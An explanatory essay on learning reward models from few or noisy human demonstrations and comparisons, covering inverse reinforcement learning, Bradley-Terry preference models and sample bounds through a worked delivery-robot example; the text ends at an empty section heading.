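# Learning a reward model from few and noisy observations

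## What is being learned, and from what data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Somebody has to supply that number. In a video game, the score usually works. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that there is no obvious formula for how well a robot has cleaned a table or scrambled an egg. A crude formula can produce behaviour that scores well but that no one wanted.

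Reward learning replaces the hand-written formula with a reward model, a function that a computer fits to evidence of what people want. The evidence is usually recordings of someone doing the task or judgements about which of two attempts is better, though *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also lists numerical scores and ratings such as "good", "okay" and "bad". All of it takes human time to produce and contains mistakes. Both problems are worst at the start of a project, when there is little evidence to average over.

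### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, whose parts Arora and Doshi set out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A state is the situation at one moment, such as the square on which a robot stands. An action is a move open to the agent there. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function attaches a number to each state, or to each state and action together, and a discount factor can shrink rewards that arrive late. (Short tasks often do without discounting, and the example below does too.)

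A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states, and usually actions, from one run of the task, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Training an agent means searching for a policy with a high expected return, and a reward model replaces the reward function during that search.

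Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by four routes, which differ in length and in how much mud they cross. The true reward is −1 for every step and a further −3 for every muddy square.

| Route | Steps | Muddy squares | True return | Return if mud costs w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −7 | −(4 + w) |
| C | 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| D | 4 | 2 | −10 | −(4 + 2w) |

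The designer knows that the penalty for a step is 1 and must learn w, the penalty for mud measured in steps. The step penalty can be fixed because doubling every penalty would not change the best route. The route depends on how many clean steps the robot should take to avoid one muddy square. An error in w can therefore change the route. At the true value of 3, the best route is A, but a learner that estimated w = 1 would give B a return of −5 and send the robot through the mud.

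The features of this task are steps and muddy squares, and the return is a weighted sum of them. Much of the older literature assumes this form. When nobody can list the features, a neural network computes the reward from the raw state instead.

### Two learning problems

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are trajectories recorded while someone tries to do the task. Arora and Doshi define the problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given the task without its reward function. Most methods propose a reward, work out how an agent would behave under it, measure the difference between that behaviour and the demonstrations, adjust the reward and repeat. If an operator drives the delivery robot along A, the learner looks for values of w that make A a sensible choice, and there are usually many.

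The other problem starts from comparisons. A person watches two trajectories, or two segments, and picks the better one. To turn such answers into a reward, the learner needs an assumption about how a person's choice depends on the returns, and nearly everyone uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))]

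R is the return that the reward model gives a trajectory, and β ≥ 0 measures how reliable the judge is. The judge chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the trajectory with the higher return when β is very large. The second form of the equation shows that the choice probabilities depend on the returns only through their difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

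A and B differ in cost by 1, so with β = 1, a judge who shares the true costs prefers A about 73% of the time. A and D differ by 4, so the same judge prefers A about 98% of the time.

To fit the reward model, the learner computes the probability that the current model gives to each recorded answer, takes the negative logarithm as a penalty, and changes the model to reduce the total penalty. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, where the difference in return is w − 2. A model with w = 1 gives that answer a probability of 0.27, for a penalty of 1.31, while a model with w = 3 gives it a probability of 0.73, for a penalty of 0.31, so this answer raises the estimate of w. A neural network with no listed features learns from the same penalty, and so do methods that begin from a ranking of several trajectories, since a ranking implies an answer for every pair. Comparisons cannot separate β from the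 scale of the reward, because doubling either has the same effect on the probabilities. In the delivery example, the known cost of a step sets the scale, and β must then be assumed or measured separately.

The same idea applies to demonstrations. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues treat each kind of feedback as a noisy choice among options, where the chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with β times its value. If the operator chooses among whole routes this way with β = 1, about 70% of the recordings will show A, 26% B, 3% C and 1% D. If the operator never errs, a demonstration of A amounts to three comparisons: A over B, A over C and A over D.

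Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people judge behaviour only roughly by the sum of its rewards. In their task, which resembles the one above, a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid loses 1 point for a plain square and 2 for a brick one, gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. They trained people on these rules, discarded those who had not understood them, and were left with 1,812 judgements of pairs of short segments from 50 people. Regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour, predicted the judgements better than summed reward did. Another case from the paper shows why. A car speeding towards a wall has not yet lost any points, and a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape has lost a few, but most people would prefer the second segment.

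This objection applies to segments. Knox and colleagues show that the two models of judgement coincide when moves have deterministic outcomes and both trajectories start at the same point and run to the end of the task, so the objection does not apply to the four delivery routes. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates judgements of whole trajectories, although this makes it harder to work out which step deserved the credit. The Bradley-Terry model is still commonly used, for instance in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where people compare clips that share a start, a goal and a layout of obstacles.

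### What makes a stage early

Three things tend to be missing when a project begins, and they need not arrive together.

In this setting, no person or machine is available to demonstrate the task well. People may lack the skill. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an untrained person guiding a robot's arm through a household chore. In other cases, people are physically unable to demonstrate the task. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) observes that the regular users of a lower-body exoskeleton are people with paralysis, who cannot demonstrate walking in it but can say which of two gaits they prefer. There is also no trained agent to supply good examples. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the first clips came from a policy with random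 settings, so the early judges chose between two poor attempts. For the delivery robot, that could mean two runs that wander about and never arrive.

Learning may also have to begin with no comparisons at all, which *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) calls a cold start. This is a problem for any method that selects pairs by the reward model's uncertainty, because there is no useful model yet. The usual remedy is to choose the first items to label without using the model. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), where a label gives the reward of a single transition, the method draws its first 64 labels at random. Starting with 200 or 400 instead made little difference to the total number of labels needed, though 64 did slightly better.

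Some relevant features may also be missing, and this shortage is easier to overlook. If the designer of the delivery robot had never thought of mud, a reward built on steps alone would give B and D the same return, though their true returns differ by 3, and no penalty per step could explain why anyone would choose A over B. More answers of the same sort would not help. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues argue in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) that for most real tasks nobody can list every relevant feature in advance. Learning from the raw state avoids the need for a list, but then many reward functions fit the data. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop, and from one demonstration the robot cannot tell whether the person cares about the laptop, about keeping the cup upright or about curved paths. Telling these apart takes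 far more data, and more varied data.

### Where the errors come from

"Noisy data" can mean three different things here, with different remedies.

Behaviour noise is error in what the demonstrator does. The operator may know that mud is worth avoiding but miss a turning and drive B. Haste increases this noise. In the user study of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants steered an agent that moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if they did nothing. They could take their time over comparisons. One value of β is therefore unlikely to describe the same person in both tasks.

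Label noise is error in the judgement, such as picking B over A when A is better. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for such mistakes, but it assumes they are common when the returns are close and very rare when they are far apart. Real judges also make mistakes that don't depend on this gap, such as pressing the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random regardless of the pair, which lowers the predicted chance of preferring A to D from 98% to 93% and caps every prediction at 95%. Errors may also cluster on certain items. *CleanRM* (2026), which deals with yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, shows that when an item's error rate is high, ordinary training tends to make the reward model memorise the wrong verdict. These error rates generally cannot be estimated from noisy labels alone, so the method uses a small set of clean labels to estimate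 them.

Recording noise arises in the learner's own sensors. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car learning from traffic that other vehicles partly hide. Suppose the delivery robot's camera misses the muddy square on B and logs the route as four clean steps. A judge who correctly prefers A to B then appears to prefer six clean steps to four. No value of w can account for that preference, so a learner that treats its log as accurate will attribute the correct judgement to human error. One response is to sample several plausible true histories for each noisy recording and learn from all of them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does this to learn a reward in the form of a small state machine that tracks progress through a task.

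### Three costs

A method described as needing little data may need few demonstrations, few comparisons or few environment steps. An environment step is one action the agent takes in the world or in a simulator.

Demonstrations take longer to collect than comparisons but carry more information. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021), a person needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. A demonstration therefore took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 4, or less if people judged several pairs after one reading. But a comparison yields less than one bit of information, while a written summary potentially yields thousands. Larian and colleagues similarly found that, in a small simulated grid, five demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than five queries of any other kind, and comparisons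 overtook demonstrations only with unlimited data. Their simulated teacher was an expert, which an early project lacks, so I would not assume the result holds for an unskilled demonstrator without further evidence.

The time a comparison takes depends heavily on what the judge has to look at. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare clips of one or two seconds, which made them some fifty to eighty times faster than the book readers. The researchers estimated that 5,000 such labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Generating each question can also take time. In the user study of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the computer took around 45 seconds to generate each query, and several participants complained about the wait.

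Environment steps take longer on a physical robot than in a simulator. The agent needs them to produce trajectories for people to judge, and again to train on the finished reward model. Fitting the reward model to existing rankings needs none, as Brown and colleagues stress, because it is then an ordinary classification problem. The delivery robot would have to drive 23 steps to record all four routes once, after which a judge could compare all six pairs without the robot moving again.

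## Why do a few demonstrations leave the reward undetermined?

Suppose that the delivery robot's operator knows every street, never errs and drives route A. This assumption leaves the shortage of data as the only problem; the effects of poor driving are covered later. The operator picks A only if no other route counts as fewer steps. A counts as 6 steps and B as 4 + w, so w must be at least 2. Route D only requires w to be at least 1, and C is worse than A whatever the value of w. The recording therefore shows only that a muddy square counts as at least 2 steps, which is consistent with the true value of 3 but also with 2.1, 10 or a million.

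Further recordings of A only repeat the same inequality. On this map, the robot will drive A under any value of w that satisfies it (at exactly 2 it is indifferent between A and B), but the value can matter on another map. Suppose a new delivery offers a clean route of 8 steps and a route of 4 steps with one muddy square. The operator would take the muddy route, for a total penalty of 7, while a robot that had settled on w = 10 would take the clean one. A recording of the operator's choice would show that w is at most 4. Together, the two recordings from different maps would confine w to between 2 and 4.

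### Rewards that explain everything

If the designer also had to learn the step penalty c, A would be a best route whenever c ≥ 0 and w ≥ 2c. That range includes c = w = 0, where the reward is zero everywhere and all four routes are optimal, including the operator's choice of A.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this is a general feature of the problem. They described the complete set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, in tasks with finitely many states. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as follows, where action 1 stands for whatever the expert does in each state:

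(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. P₁ contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent copies the expert, and Pₐ contains the same probabilities for action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the expert's discounted return from each state. The left-hand side is therefore how much more future return the agent gets from the expert's move than from action a, and the condition requires that this difference is never negative.

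Setting R to zero satisfies the condition. So does any positive multiple of a solution, or the sum of any two solutions. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every state's reward also preserves a solution. This ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the expert's action in every state, which is more than any finite set of demonstrations can provide. More recordings of the same task can therefore at best narrow the possibilities to this set of rewards, but cannot identify one reward within it.

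### Matching the expert without finding the reward

One response is to aim only to perform as well as the expert on the same task, without identifying the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) do this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and record the expert's average total of each feature along a trajectory, with later steps discounted. For route A, the totals are 6 steps and 0 muddy squares. An agent with the same average totals as the expert must earn the same average return, whatever the weights are. If the two sets of totals are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the average returns differ by at most ε.

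Their algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. At each step, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, trains a policy that is optimal for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε or below. The designer can then choose one policy from the list or mix several at random.

On the delivery map, with the four routes as the only options and no discounting, the algorithm takes two rounds if the first policy drives D. D has two fewer steps than the expert's route, A, and two more muddy squares, so the weights that best separate them reward each step and penalise each muddy square equally. An agent trained on those weights takes the longest clean route, C. The weights that now separate A from both D and C by the widest margin penalise each step, and each muddy square 2.5 times as much.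 The best route for those weights is A, so the margin drops to zero and the algorithm stops. The robot drives perfectly with a mud penalty of 2.5 instead of 3. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method does not necessarily recover the underlying reward, and their guarantee doesn't depend on recovering it.

The guarantee covers only the task the expert demonstrated. A penalty of 2.5 happens to be good enough on the new map above, but a different first policy could have led to a different penalty.

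### Choosing the least committed explanation

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching is itself ambiguous, because different mixtures of behaviour can have the same totals. If half the recordings showed A and half D, the averages would be 5 steps and 1 muddy square. A mixture of 60% B, 20% C and 20% D has exactly the same averages and never uses A. Their remedy is to choose, among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated totals, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has the form

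P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z

where f(τ) lists the feature totals of trajectory τ, θ lists the weights and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the same assumption about a noisy operator that gave A about 70% of the recordings in the delivery example.

To fit θ, the learner moves the weights in the direction of the demonstrated feature totals minus the average totals that the formula predicts, and repeats this until the two agree. A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the prediction in two sweeps. The backward sweep starts from the destination and adds up, for each state, the exponentiated returns of all the ways to finish from there. These sums give the probability of each action. The forward sweep starts from the origin and uses those probabilities to compute how often the agent is expected to visit each state. When actions have deterministic outcomes,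 the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local optimum.

Maximum entropy determines which distribution to choose, but it doesn't supply missing information about the reward. Suppose the learner has only the recording of A, and the step penalty is fixed at 1. At w = 3, the formula predicts an average of 0.28 muddy squares per trip. The recording has none, so the learner raises w. The prediction is still slightly above zero at w = 10, and no finite w brings it to zero, so the learner keeps raising w. Repeating the same demonstration makes the problem worse. Ten recordings of A are about 23 times as likely under w = 10 as under the true value, w = 3, because at w = 3 the formula gives B a probability of about a quarter. A perfect operator never takes B, and the learner fits that reliability as a strong dislike of mud. A penalty on large weights, which Ziebart and colleagues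 discuss, would keep w finite, but the size of the penalty would then determine the estimate.

The method works much better when the demonstrations differ. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They fitted weights for 22 features, such as road type, speed and kinds of turn, to roughly 1,850 trips and tested the result on 7,403 others. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for the fastest route. They assumed that one set of weights applied to all the trips, which had many different origins and destinations. Each new trip could therefore rule out weights that earlier ones had allowed, as the second map did for the delivery robot.

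A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, better handles tasks whose outcomes are partly random. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at that time.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many demonstrations suffice for their algorithm to come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ. The number m must satisfy

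m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. Their test task was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks with one feature for each, and γ was 0.99. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the return there cannot exceed 100. To come within 10 of the expert with 95% probability, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations. To come within 1, it asks for about 10 million.

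No early project could collect that many, but the formula gives a number that is always enough, and far fewer are often sufficient. For the delivery robot's two features and the same settings, it gives about 1,750 demonstrations, although a single recording of A gives the exact totals because they don't vary from run to run. The formula must hold for every task with k features, including those where chance plays a large part. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, for example, each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction and the starting cell is random, so the expert's totals vary a great deal between runs.

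The method of proof also accounts for part of the number. Abbeel and Ng bound the combined error over all the features, which introduces the factor k. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the number of demonstrations needed to estimate every total accurately grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. When the absolute weights sum to at most 1, controlling the largest single error is enough. This removes the factor of 64 and leaves about 1,600 demonstrations. That is still a lot, and even then only good performance on the demonstrated task is guaranteed.

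Komanduru and Honorio derived a minimum number of observations. With fewer, any method will fail at least half the time on the problems they construct. The minimum grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states, and comes to about 800 for 1,000 states.

Komanduru and Honorio's bound is a minimum number of observed movements between states, not of demonstrations. They assume that the learner already knows the optimal policy and must estimate the transition probabilities from these movements. Success means finding some reward that makes the known policy optimal, which need not be the true reward. The proof uses a constructed family of tasks with rewards that depend only on the state and two actions, one of which leads to every state with equal probability. The bound does not constrain the delivery robot, whose designer has a map. It matters for a robot in an unfamiliar place,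 where the learner needs data about how the world responds to actions before it can interpret anyone's behaviour. In simulations with seven states, all five methods tested succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below a related bound.

### What a worse driver can add

A perfect demonstrator puts a lower limit on how bad the avoided actions are but no upper limit. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that weaker demonstrators can supply the upper limit if the learner knows how weak they are. In their setting, the learner observes an optimal expert and other, weaker ones. For each weaker expert, it knows ξ, the most that the expert's expected return can fall short of the optimum.

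Suppose a second operator drives B, and the designer knows that this operator never loses more than 1.5 compared with the best route. B loses w − 2 compared with A, so w can be at most 3.5. The perfect operator's choice of A shows that w is at least 2, so the designer has narrowed w to between 2 and 3.5 without a second map.

Poiani and colleagues prove a general version. They write every reward that fits the optimal expert as the sum of a penalty, of any size, on actions the expert never takes and a term that shifts reward between states without changing the ordering of actions. Each weaker demonstrator limits the penalty only on actions that they take and the expert avoids. A second operator who also drove A would add nothing, and neither would one whose ξ was as large as the greatest possible return, since every reward would satisfy that bound. The useful demonstrators therefore behave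 differently from the expert but do nearly as well.

This may help less at the start of a project than it appears to, because it requires an optimal expert as well as the weaker ones, and someone must supply ξ before the reward is known. The zero reward also still fits the demonstrations, because all behavior is equally good under it, although the known cost of a step rules it out in the delivery example. Poiani and colleagues also found that estimating the smaller set of rewards accurately takes more samples than estimating the set from a single expert.

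### More demonstrations of the same thing

The delivery example suggests that extra demonstrations help little unless they cover new situations. An experiment with neural-network rewards in *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for this. It compared two methods that learn a reward from the raw state. The first, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from the agent's, while training the agent to reach states that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. AIRL approximates maximum-entropy IRL in tasks too large for exact calculation. The second, the paper's own BC-IRL method, trains the agent briefly on the current reward, measures how far the agent's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states, and adjusts the reward to reduce that difference in the next round of training.

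In their simplest task, a point must move to the centre of a square, and the learner sees four demonstrations, one from each corner. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the four demonstrated tracks and low everywhere else. BC-IRL learned a reward that rises towards the centre from every direction. Both rewards fit the demonstrations. Szot and colleagues then trained new agents from starting points between the corners. The agents' final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, and even an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL reached only 0.36. These averages cover three training runs, and the results for AIRL and the exact method varied widely between runs. With three times as much training, an agent using AIRL's reward did eventually find the centre.

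In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal. All the demonstrations had goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. For the tests, Szot and colleagues froze the reward and trained new agents on goals from larger cubes. They also repeated the procedure with fewer demonstrations. The table gives the success rates.

| Demonstrations | BC-IRL, 0.2 m (training) | BC-IRL, 0.4 m | BC-IRL, 0.55 m | AIRL, 0.2 m (training) | AIRL, 0.4 m | AIRL, 0.55 m |
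|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 96% | 93% | 38% |
| 50 | 96% | 91% | 70% | 96% | 88% | 40% |
| 25 | 99% | 99% | 56% | 95% | 84% | 48% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% | 69% | 97% | 84% | 42% |

Success on the training goals barely changes between 100 demonstrations and 5, so it is a poor guide to whether the learner has found the right reward. Success on the widest range of goals is much lower at every number of demonstrations. The demonstrations all come from a small cube that covers only about 5% of the volume of the largest cube, and 100 of them give little more information about the rest than 5 do.

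The effect of having fewer demonstrations is less clear. AIRL's success on the middle range fell from 93% to 84%, which looks like a real decline, but BC-IRL did as well there with 5 demonstrations as with 100. On the widest range, BC-IRL dropped from 76% to 56% with 25 demonstrations but recovered to 69% with 5. Its results varied by 12 to 19 percentage points between runs, so these differences may be due to chance. AIRL's success on the widest range rose from 38% to 42%, although the paper's text describes this as a drop. The method made a larger difference here than the number of demonstrations. That may not hold for tasks more complicated than reaching for a point, where five examples could miss something important even within the demonstrated region.

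### Planning less far ahead

A learner with little data can also restrict the kinds of behaviour that it tries to explain. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) studies one way to do this, by assuming a shorter planning horizon than the expert's. The discount factor γ controls this horizon. At γ = 0.99, rewards a hundred steps away still matter, while at γ = 0.9 little beyond the next few dozen steps does. Most IRL methods use the expert's true discount factor.

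Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the expert's return and that of an agent trained on the learned reward. Their bound adds an estimation error, which comes from having few examples, to a planning error, which comes from using too short a horizon. With N observed pairs of states and actions, the estimation error is proportional to

[1 / (1 − γ)²] × √(log(number of states × number of possible policies) / N)

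where the possible policies are those that some reward could make optimal at that γ. A longer horizon makes more policies possible, so more of them fit a small data set by accident. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides the factor in front by 100 and also shrinks the set of policies. The same change raises the planning error from zero to 90 times the largest reward, when no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. The formula is therefore too pessimistic to pick a horizon with, but it explains why one somewhere in between could do best.

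Xu and colleagues tested this on four kinds of grid task, with ten random examples of each, using two IRL methods, one of them maximum-entropy IRL. They counted the states in which the trained agent chose a different action from the expert. The expert's γ was always 0.99, and the best γ for learning was lower than that in all four tasks with both methods.

The best horizon first shortened and then lengthened as data accumulated. With very few examples it was fairly long, because the learner had to look ahead to work out what to do in many unseen states from the few it had seen. With a moderate amount of data it was much shorter, because overfitting had become the main problem. A rule such as "the less data, the shorter the horizon" would therefore be wrong at the start of a project, when examples are fewest.

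Xu and colleagues instead choose the horizon by cross-validation. They hold out 20% of the expert's state-action pairs, learn a reward from the rest at each of 20 random values of γ, and keep the value whose agent best matches the expert on the held-out pairs. In their tests, this did almost as well as choosing γ with full knowledge of the expert's policy. With only five demonstrations, though, 20% is equivalent to one trajectory, which may cover too few kinds of situation to identify the best horizon.

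## What goes wrong when the demonstrations are poor or noisy?

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot has one recording, in which the operator missed a turning and took route B, which counts as 7 steps, instead of route A, which counts as 6. A learner that assumes perfect driving must conclude that no route is better than B, and therefore that a muddy square counts as at most 2 steps, when the true value is 3. Most methods therefore allow for mistakes, and the reward they learn depends on which kinds of mistake they allow for.

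### A demonstrator who errs at random

The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, meaning the probability of each trajectory is proportional to exp(βR(τ)), where β is the rationality parameter. This rule gave A about 70% of the recordings and B 26% at β = 1. At β = 3, the shares are 95% and 5%. Under this model, the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is. In tasks with too many trajectories to list, the same formula gives the probability of each action, with the expected future return in place of R.

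Now fit w to the recording of B, with β = 1 and the step penalty fixed at 1. Maximum likelihood picks the value that makes the recording most probable, which is the value at which the formula predicts an average of one muddy square per trip. Since D has two muddy squares and A and C have none, D must be exactly as likely as A and C together:

exp(−(4 + 2w)) = exp(−6) + exp(−9)

The solution is w = 0.98, so the learner counts mud as about 1 step instead of 3. Route B then counts as 4.98 steps and A as 6, so the robot will take B on every trip, although the operator makes that mistake on about one trip in four.

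The evidence for the wrong value is weak, since B is only 2.2 times as probable at w = 0.98 (57%) as at w = 3 (26%). A learner that kept track of every plausible value would remain uncertain, but maximum likelihood keeps only the best-fitting one.

More recordings correct the error. In the long run, an operator with β = 1 crosses an average of 0.28 muddy squares per trip, and only w = 3 predicts that average. The robot gives up A only if the recorded average exceeds 0.58, the average the formula predicts at w = 2.

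| Recordings | Chance that the robot learns the wrong route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.6% |

The chance doesn't fall smoothly because muddy squares come in whole numbers. With three recordings, two trips along B are enough to mislead the learner, but with only two recordings, both must show B or one must show D. These figures also apply only when the learner has the correct value of β.

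### Errors that point the same way

Random errors cancel because the operator makes them less often when they lose more reward, as the model predicts. Suppose instead that the operator wrongly believes mud is harmless to the motors and drives as if w were 1.5. With β = 1, this operator takes B on 54% of trips and A on 33%. As recordings accumulate, the estimate settles at 1.5, and the robot becomes increasingly certain to drive B. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this case of a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective. Its guarantees then apply to the mistaken reward, and collecting more demonstrations does not remove the bias.

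A wrong assumption about β does less harm, according to the same analysis, because it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant. If an operator has β = 0.2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner will eventually estimate penalties of 0.2 for a step and 0.6 for mud. The ratio is still 3, so the robot still drives A. But this works only if the learner can rescale the reward. With the step penalty fixed at 1, the estimate of w for this operator settles at about 1.9, and the robot drives B however many recordings it has.

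### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

People's errors are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs. They argue that we cannot tell from a person's behaviour alone which of their choices are mistakes.

They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The learner sees only the behaviour. An operator who always drives B might think mud matters little and plan perfectly, or might know how much it matters and never notice the turning for A. The operator might even want long, muddy trips and reliably choose the opposite of what they want. Every possible reward fits the recordings when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always drives B.

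This differs from the ambiguity that few demonstrations leave. Earlier, a second map narrowed the range of w because the learner could assume that the operator chose well on both maps. If the operator's rationality is unknown, the learner can explain the choice on each new map as another mistake.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Once a program has that, it needs only a few more instructions to produce a useless explanation, such as a reward of zero with a planner that ignores it, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. An explanation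 that people would accept is longer because it must also describe how strong each bias is in each situation. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The proofs in this argument assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that acceptable explanations are longer, citing evidence that people disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about what counts as rational.

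Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a machine can learn rewards from enough data and a few assumptions that don't come from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, since they routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree.

Assumptions about human behaviour will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in them affects the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. They also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so a more accurate model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error.

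A bias that the learner knows about can even be useful. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so their behavior reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one is larger.

Evidence other than behaviour can also help the learner tell a mistake from a preference. The fixed penalty for each step already rules out an operator who enjoys long trips. If the operator looks at both routes and says that A is better, the learner can infer that driving B was a mistake. This assumes that the false belief that affected the driving doesn't also affect the answer, and operators make other errors when they compare routes.

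### Scoring the demonstrations

The most direct fix is to give good demonstrations more weight. Each recorded state-action pair gets a confidence score, which is the probability that it came from an optimal policy. The learner multiplies the pair's weight by its score and divides by the average score, so that the weighted data resemble an expert's. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) that scores for a small portion of the demonstrations can significantly improve imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrations. One of their methods trains a classifier on the scored portion and uses it to predict scores for the rest.

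Someone who can already tell good behaviour from bad has to provide the first scores. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) reran Wu and colleagues' methods for comparison but had no scores available, so it calculated them from the demonstrators' true rewards. That is possible on a benchmark, where the true reward is known, but not in a project that still has to learn it.

In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations through Dynamics Evaluation*, Bu, Ma and colleagues (2023) score movements by their direction instead of using human scores. While a robot's gripper approaches an object, they measure the angle between its movement and the straight line to the target, and give the movement a low score if the angle exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. They report that this raised the success rate by 40.3% over the original algorithm and by 13.5% over simply filtering out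 noise.

The rule works because the designer already knows a large part of the reward, namely where the target is and that the gripper should go straight there. A rule that favours heading straight for the destination could be harmful in the delivery task. Route A is better than B but takes two more steps to avoid the mud, so the rule would score it lower.

A learner can instead discard recordings that differ from the rest, which requires no scores but requires most of the recordings to be good. With five recordings from an operator with β = 1, A is in the majority about 83% of the time. But when there are many recordings from the operator who underestimates mud, B is in the majority, so the filter would discard the good drives.

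### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

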